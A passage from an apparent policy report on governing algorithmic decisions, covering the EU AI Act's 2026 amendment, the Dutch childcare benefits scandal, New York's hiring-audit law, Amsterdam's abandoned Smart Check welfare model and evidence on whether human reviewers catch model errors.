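The Act sets no specific duty for performative behaviour or downstream impact. It deals with feedback loops mainly as a source of bias in data, so a developer could satisfy that rule and still miss fraudsters who learn to imitate honest applicants. No article requires a deployer to trace a mistaken suspicion to the other registers where it has been copied. Data protection law helps a little, because an organisation that corrects personal data must normally tell the recipients, but this duty begins only when somebody discovers the mistake.

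The Act also requires less independent checking before sale than its supporters might expect. Among the uses on the high-risk list, only some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by an outside body. Developers of hiring or benefits software assess their own compliance. Authorities can later fine organisations up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the duties. These fines do not cover the duty to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, for which each country chooses its own penalty. Countries also decide how far to fine public bodies.

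### Later dates and exempt systems

Most of these duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which had been due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

| Systems | Date for the main high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
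| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to many countries' slowness in setting up authorities and assessment procedures. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the amendment for the opposite reason to most rights groups, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment allowed more time without fixing this. The law firm White & Case likewise advises businesses, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, that the delay does not materially reduce the work required.

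The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which gives developers a reason not to fix flaws they discover in older systems.

The amendment also weakened a duty that covers all AI systems, including Bank A's filter. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level.

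### Sensitive data and tests for bias

The amendment may help deployers find hazards in one respect. Bank A's privacy office had refused to let data scientists test for ethnic bias because the tests required sensitive personal data. The original AI Act made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends the exception to deployers of those systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. A bank in Bank A's position can now cite an explicit legal basis for such tests.

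The test must be strictly necessary to find or correct bias that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also protect the sensitive data, restrict access to them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reported that Europe's data protection authorities asked for similarly tight limits in January 2026.

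The article gives permission but states that it does not oblige these organisations to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias once the main duties apply, but Bank A could still legally decline to run the test. It might also lack the data, since banks do not usually record customers' ethnicity. Another condition forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, which protects customers' privacy but could make the test harder for an outside auditor to repeat.

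### Rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law come with safeguards. For contracts and consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap. Bank A's analysts decide whether to refer a customer, so the article probably does not cover their decisions, however much they rely on the model. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

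The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). People can also complain to a supervisory authority if they think an organisation has broken the Act (the law firm Steptoe, *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*). An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to an explanation may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

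The amendment kept the start date for this right but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and exempted most older systems. Few people are therefore likely to benefit from the right before December 2027. Even then, a claimant who receives a clear explanation of a wrong decision will still need an appeal process or a court with the power to reverse it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

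The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much damage errors can do when they pass between offices and nobody with the power to correct them does so. Parents received the benefits in advance. When the tax authority suspected fraud or found certain mistakes in their paperwork, it often demanded repayment of a whole year's benefits, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

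In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the tax authority's main processes and identified three mechanisms that made them hazardous.

The first was poor coordination. Several divisions could enter and update fraud signals in a central database, but they followed different standards. Caseworkers could not easily tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. Staff could make a serious decision about a family based on a record whose meaning and origin they did not know.

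The second was a feedback loop around a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any new signal about someone on the list and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. Repeated checks can be harmful even if every caseworker is careful. If each check had a 2% chance of wrongly finding fraud, an innocent person would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful finding after ten independent checks.

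The third was debt collectors' misunderstanding of a box marked "1x1". Officials used it for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return and whose cases needed further assessment. The collectors, who had been given wrong information, believed the box marked proven fraud and therefore thought these people had no right to a personal payment plan. This could happen without any model error because the two offices understood the same record differently.

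Enbergs and colleagues analysed the events with hindsight and relied heavily on a 2021 investigation by the accounting firm PwC. Their short paper does not estimate how many families each mechanism harmed. It also cannot show that an STPA done beforehand would have found the same problems, or that managers would have fixed them.

Outside scrutiny did exist. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017 but could only make recommendations. The highest administrative court could have overturned decisions, but until October 2019 it accepted the tax authority's harsh interpretation of the repayment rules. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for the database of fraud signals. By then, families had lost their homes. The case is good evidence for enforceable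 rights, but it also shows that such rights give little protection if courts accept the rule causing the harm or a regulator acts years later.

The AI Act would probably have covered only part of the problem. Selecting benefit claimants for checks could count as a high-risk use, so the authority would have had to assess its effects and plan for complaints. But a rights assessment of the risk model could easily have left out the "1x1" box, because it was an ordinary administrative record.

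### What a Dutch city's register left out

After the scandal, Dutch authorities put more effort into algorithm registers, which are public lists describing the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people could learn from the register of an unnamed city, which contained 18 systems in use and 2 retired ones.

The study concerned Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether someone is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people wrote to reflect the law, and does not learn from examples. The city labelled it high-risk, but it might not count as AI under the AI Act, which is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. The hazards of using it are still relevant to machine learning, because caseworkers can over-rely on either kind of tool.

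Eight people took part: four city employees, two members of a municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them joined workshops in which they added missing people, institutions and questions to a map of the system. The researchers combined the six maps and carried out an STPA. It produced four scenarios that readers could not have worked out from the register alone:

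- A caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation that Avola has made from outdated personal data, and denies someone benefits. The register emphasised that caseworkers have the final say, but could not show whether they had enough time or freedom to disagree.
- The city handles complaints one by one and never notices that they have a common cause. Each complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case.
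- The ombudsman cannot establish whether Avola applies the law correctly. The city's rights assessment mentioned "legal tests" without describing them.
- A civil society organisation wants to go to court but cannot obtain the error rates it needs as evidence.

The register recorded only that the city had carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. The researchers obtained the rights assessment and found no evidence of rights violations. But in answer to the question about how the city measured errors, staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. A reader who saw the assessment listed in the register might wrongly conclude that someone had measured how often Avola was wrong.

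The scenarios describe what could happen, and the study did not find anyone who had been wrongly denied benefits by the city. It included no caseworkers, claimants or software developers. Some of the most revealing evidence came from the internal document, so it is unclear how much the workshops added. The ombudsman's staff also doubted the value of the exercise. One said that the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power", and the staff cared more about how a decision affected a citizen than about how the system worked.

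### What auditors with access found

The Rotterdam Court of Auditors, which examines the city's government, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. De Troya and colleagues report that it could not tell whom the city's register was meant to inform. Registers may contain too little detail for specialists and still be too technical for most citizens. One proposed remedy is to write them for ombudsmen, journalists and civil society organisations, who can use the details on citizens' behalf.

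Auditors with legal access to an organisation can find more than people who only read a register. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine did not meet basic requirements. The weaknesses included poor control over how algorithms performed, possible bias and inadequate protection against unauthorised access. The auditors chose which nine to examine, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms are deficient.

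Its later report, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), was broader but less in-depth. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or testing. Only 5% of these were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The audit office, which had the authority to question every ministry, learned about roughly 400 systems missing from the register, but it still depended on the organisations to report what they had.

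### New York's hiring law

New York City tried compulsory audits by private auditors. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio covers only one kind of problem. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1 but would be useless for finding good employees.

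*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The investigators could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because some might not use a hiring tool, and others might have decided that their tool plays too small a part in hiring for the law to apply. Employers do not have to publish that decision. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most tools were fair by this measure, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason to conclude that the law did not cover them.

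Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found related problems with the law. It did not clearly define central terms, including those that determined which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers therefore decided among themselves much of what it meant in practice.

The city's enforcement was also weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance.

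An employer that cared only about money might reasonably have ignored the law. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately, so a year of illegal use could cost up to $546,500. If an audit costs $20,000, the employer would save money by complying only if it had at least a 4% chance of receiving the maximum fine. There were two complaints in two years, so the chance was probably much lower.

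### Paperwork and stock-taking

Critics of binding duties can cite this record to argue that the duties produce documents instead of safety. Avola, for example, completed its rights assessment form without measuring the tool's errors. Smaller deployers may not even complete the form. A practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the AI Act writes that many of these deployers regard compliance as the vendor's job (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals).

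De Troya and colleagues, however, cite research by Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who found that registers can have a "disciplinary effect". Public organisations that had to fill them in took stock of their algorithms, identified risks and checked whether they had suitable safeguards. This is a benefit, because an organisation cannot control a system that its managers do not know about. But the finding does not show that these organisations made fewer wrongful decisions afterwards.

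Even a badly completed form can be useful if an outsider reads it. The city had no error figures for Avola before the assessment either, but because the form called for them, the researchers could identify the gap, and an inspector could have ordered the city to fill it. The register showed only the word "yes" in place of this document. Publishing the assessments, with sensitive details removed, would take the city little effort and let ombudsmen and journalists challenge them.

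New York's experience supports the narrower criticism that a law achieves little when organisations can decide without explanation that it does not apply to them. The AI Act also lets developers conclude that a system for a listed use poses no significant risk, but they must document their reasons and register the system, and authorities can demand to see the assessment. This is better than New York's arrangement, although the 2026 amendment reduced the information developers must register.

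Deployers may be harder to find. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, but most private companies do not have to. A supervisor could therefore know which hiring programs are on the market without knowing which employers use them.

### The enforcement data that would settle it

To find out whether binding duties reduce harm, supervisors would need to inspect a random sample of organisations that use high-risk systems, including some that claim to be exempt. If 20% of a sample of 400 had serious violations, the true share would probably be between 16% and 24%. Inspections prompted by complaints could not provide such an estimate, because people rarely complain about systems they do not know about. Counts of completed assessments, published registers or fines cannot show whether the duties reduce harm either. A low number of fines, for example, could mean good compliance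 or few inspections.

Inspectors should check decisions as well as documents. At each organisation, they could take a random sample of decisions, such as rejected benefit claims, and have independent caseworkers decide them again without seeing the original result. Supervisors would then publish the share of wrong decisions, the changes they ordered, and how long people waited for a correction.

To learn whether enforcement caused any improvement, a supervisor with too few inspectors to cover every organisation could choose at random which ones to inspect in the first year. A year later, it would repeat the review of decisions at both the inspected organisations and those still waiting. If the inspected organisations had better documents but just as many wrongful decisions, the critics would be right about paperwork. If they made fewer wrongful decisions and corrected them sooner, that would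 be much stronger evidence for binding duties than anything so far from New York or the Dutch registers.

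## The view that some systems should not be built

Engineering controls, hazard analysis and legal duties all concern how an organisation builds and uses a model. But some researchers and rights groups argue that certain decisions should not rely on predictions about people at all, and that testing and oversight cannot correct the mistake of doing so. Civil society representatives in the Dutch bank study had similar doubts about technical solutions. Amnesty International (2023) wrote in a briefing on Dutch policy that it is almost impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination.

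### Predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed argument in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They criticise predictive optimisation, in which a machine learning prediction about a person's future determines a decision about that person. For example, a college might train a model to predict applicants' first-year grades and admit those with the best predictions. The definition excludes a model trained to imitate admissions officers, because it copies past judgements instead of forecasting an outcome. It also excludes predictive policing that only decides where to send patrols, because no decision is made about an individual.

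The definition matters because predictive optimisation takes the choice of criteria away from officials. Officials who write a rule for welfare benefits have to argue about which circumstances should count. If they train a model instead, they choose an outcome to predict, and the criteria become whatever predicts that outcome best.

Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples, and examined eight with serious consequences, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection. They found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in all eight. But they chose the eight for their importance and wide use, and often had only circumstantial evidence because developers disclosed little. The result shows the flaws are common among prominent systems, but not that every such system has them.

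### Seven objections and their possible remedies

The table sets the seven objections beside what better practice could do about each.

| Objection | Example | What better practice can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so tutoring would not help | Test whom an intervention helps | Such experiments can take years |
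| The target differs from the real goal | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests | Choose a closer measure | Nobody can observe every crime |
| The training data do not match the people judged | A lender knows only whether the applicants it accepted repaid | Collect local data and adjust the model | The lender learns about rejected applicants only by lending to some of them |
| Life outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Publish honest accuracy figures | Some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts |
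| Errors fall unequally on groups | A model may be less accurate for a small minority | Collect more data on that minority | Definitions of fairness conflict |
| People cannot contest the result | An applicant does not know which features counted | Provide explanations and proper appeals | Appeals use up some of the promised savings |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys could have weakened patients' incentive to protect their own | Avoid features that people can manipulate | The remaining features may predict less well |

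Mismatched data is the problem engineers can do the most about. Wang and colleagues describe an American bail tool based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts detain too many people. A court with good local records could correct the tool's thresholds.

The conflict between definitions of fairness is different because it is mathematical. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants in one group have made serious errors, and 40 of 100 in another. In each group, a model flags half of the applicants with serious errors, and half of its flags are correct. In the first group, it wrongly flags 10 of the 80 applicants who made no serious error, or 12.5%. In the second, it wrongly flags 20 of 60, or 33%. Flags are equally accurate in both groups, but an applicant without serious errors is far more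 likely to be flagged in the second. Engineers can equalise the rates of wrongful flags only by making another measure unequal.

None of this proves that every use is unacceptable. Wang and colleagues think developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws, so some systems could pass. In the draft's abstract, they called the approach presumptively illegitimate, but in the published abstract (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) they say it fails "on its own terms". The newer claim is easier to test, because developers usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and researchers can measure whether a system delivers them.

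### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to meet such objections with a model called Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. A caseworker there decides whether each welfare application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

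The city wanted the model, instead of the caseworker, to choose whom to investigate, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Applicants who receive too much have to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to protect them from such debts, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

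Smart Check is a borderline case of predictive optimisation. It estimated whether an existing application deserved investigation, so the difficulty of predicting future behaviour was less of a problem than it is in bail decisions. The objections about training data, fairness and appeals still applied.

The city put extensive safeguards in place. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and postcodes. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check lists a human rights assessment, staff training and instructions not to trust the model too much. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate,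 and someone else would make the final decision.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate. That figure understates how often the model might be useful, since it was also meant to detect honest mistakes, but the objection to screening everyone to find a few does not depend on the exact percentage. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the experiment.

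### A bias corrected and a bias reversed

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudice in the investigators' work. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by Lighthouse Reports, gives these results for the original model:

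| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures showed worse treatment of non-Dutch applicants, while the last showed that the model's flags were less reliable for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model also wrongly flagged almost twice the share of applicants with a non-Western nationality as of those with a Western one.

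The data scientists tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the opposite among the other cases. The gap almost disappeared. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting increased that difference. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

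In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low, which the city could easily have changed, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

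The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources disagree about whether caseworkers assessed the same applications as the model during the pilot. If the model fully replaced caseworkers, as Lighthouse Reports says, the city could compare it only with their decisions on earlier applications.

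The evidence of bias may fairly be called "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10%. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model treated the sexes equally, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have supplied enough applications if they had kept arriving at the pilot's rate.

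More testing would also have exposed thousands more people to a model that might discriminate. In November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who was advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

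### What the failure proves

De Zwart sees Smart Check as proof that careful practice cannot fix a bad idea. De Zwart told the journalists that Amsterdam had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI and still pursued something fundamentally wrong. Reweighting might produce equal results for migrants overall while the model still treated migrant women unfairly. Such bias gets harder to detect with each further division of the population, because each group contains fewer cases.

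Ben Green criticizes technology ethics more broadly in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), arguing that it is often vague and toothless, concentrates on engineers and design choices, and serves the interests of the companies that adopt it. The criticism only partly fits Amsterdam. The city was not selling the model, and its safeguards were strong enough to end the project. But most of the safeguards concerned design, and the people who objected most strongly to building the model could only advise. City councillors learned of the pilot in the month the city had planned to start it.

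The opposite reading of Amsterdam's case is that careful practice worked. The city tested its model on real applications, found a problem and stopped before the damage spread. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam also let the journalists examine its system. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that city staff ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing.

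The evidence supports a narrower version of each reading. The tests before the pilot wrongly suggested that the model was fair and accurate enough to use. Tests during the pilot gave bad results, but they stopped the project only because an official was willing to abandon years of work. One failed model does not show that a fair one is impossible, especially since its threshold was probably wrong. But few cities will try harder than Amsterdam did, so the case is a good reason to doubt confident promises from organisations that have tested less.

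The public record is less open than the project was. The register entry, which the city last updated in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use". It still includes more equal treatment and better selection among the model's advantages, and it omits the pilot's results.

### Caseworkers and judges without a model

The strongest reply is that rejecting a model does not remove bias from the decision. Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had in effect decided to return to this process. Groot Wassink had stopped the model because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, but it could not have been certain of that with caseworkers either.

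The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council, lists the safeguards against bias in handling applications. A second person checks each decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask about religion or origin. These measures are sensible, but none would reveal whether caseworkers still send too many women for investigation. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

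A study of bail in New York City strengthens the reply. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants would miss a court date. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they used the fact that some judges release more people than other judges with similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results. In their simulations, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates.

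These are large gains, but they come from a simulation in which the model's ranking decides who goes to jail. In practice, judges can ignore the ranking. The simulation also treats jail as the only way to prevent a missed court date, though other forms of help might bring more defendants to court without jailing anyone. In an earlier article, Kleinberg and colleagues had compared some policy decisions to carrying an umbrella, where a forecast is enough to decide because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Bail is different because a high amount can itself make reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues found no real case in which a prediction alone was enough to identify the best intervention.

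People do better in other comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite research by Dressel and Farid, who found COMPAS no more accurate or fair than predictions by people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Whether a model beats human judgement therefore depends on the model, the people and the measure of success. The bail study is still a serious objection to rejecting all such models, because people jailed needlessly under the existing system are also victims of bad decisions.

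Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, answered the charge of inconsistency by pointing out that the council had always said the existing process discriminated too. Its members wanted the city to deal with low benefits, burdensome paperwork and official distrust, and replacing the caseworkers' selection with the model's would have changed none of these.

### Questions to ask before building

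A fair test would start with the decision that follows the prediction. If Amsterdam mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, it could have compared Smart Check with helping applicants complete their forms. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes about individuals, but an error would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation. This suggests that the case against prediction is strongest where the decision can punish or exclude someone.

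Developers would then have to show that the data can support the prediction. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for this, based on how social scientists judge whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the categories in Rotterdam's model could have identified its biases before the city used it. Such a review requires few resources and could stop the worst projects early, but it would not have been enough in Amsterdam, where the model was still biased after the city removed the suspicious categories.

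The city should also compare the model with its existing caseworkers, a simple points formula, and a lottery. Wang and colleagues say such formulas can match machine learning on a range of tasks. A lottery gives every applicant the same chance of being investigated, but it would find fewer errors than selection by skilled caseworkers. If 10% of applications contained serious errors, 70 random investigations would find about 7 of them, while caseworkers might find 30. A city that knew these numbers could decide openly how much unequal treatment it would accept to find the other 23.

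To get such numbers, the city would randomly assign applications to each method. Investigators would then recheck a sample without knowing which method had flagged which application. The sample should include applications that no method flagged. The caseworkers would have to meet the same standard as the model, and each method's budget should cover explanations and appeals.

Some questions remain even if the model performs best. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, explains that Dutch lawyers disagree about whether public bodies may use risk profiling without a specific law. Before spending years on development, the city would also have to decide who can refuse the project and which results would end it. About two years after design began, Amsterdam asked welfare recipients for their opinion and then overruled them.

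## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Amsterdam planned to have an employee check every Smart Check flag before anyone opened an investigation. Bank B's marketing analyst checked each list of customers, and the AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. These safeguards assume that people who check a model's output correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

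Suppose a model decides 2,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer corrects half of these errors but also overturns 5% of the 1,900 correct decisions. The review removes 50 errors and adds 95, so the error rate rises to 7.25%.

More generally, let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review lowers the error rate only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

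| Model's error rate | Value that *c*/*w* must exceed | Limit on wrongly overturned outputs if the reviewer corrects half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 10, so they improve the results of any model that errs in more than about 9% of cases. If developers cut the model's error rate from 20% to 5%, the same reviewer goes from reducing the total number of errors to increasing it.

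The formula counts all errors equally, which may be wrong. Removing 50 errors while adding 95 could be a good trade if the removed errors would have cost eligible families their benefits and the new ones are small overpayments. In this example, review is worthwhile if the average error it removes does more than 1.9 times as much harm as the average error it adds.

### People and models together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, a model alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's advice, as a human reviewer would.

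The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores vary. On average, people with a model scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the model alone. An organisation that uses human review as a safeguard needs to know whether adding people improves on the model alone. When people were better at the task than the model, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone, but when the model was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

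One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with a model that was equally accurate on these two:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. Organisations often adopt a model because it is more accurate than their staff, so the staff who review its output may be less able to tell when it is wrong.

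The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

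Both analyses average over very different experiments, many of which used paid volunteers with no stake in the outcome. Using such volunteers probably exaggerates automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

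### Professionals and a biased recommendation

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a model from discriminating. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

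The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One had no AI, and another saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women.

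Participants often went against the advice they were given. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Ignoring so much advice lost them money, but they still followed it often enough to reproduce the generic model's bias. A manager who saw how often they disagreed with the model might have concluded that the oversight was working.

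Participants in the experiment earned more by following biased advice. They also knew only six facts about each applicant and could not ask questions. A recruiter who interviews candidates might do better. But real employers reward results too, and in follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

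In medicine, researchers can often establish the right answer independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the 40 that followed were wrong.

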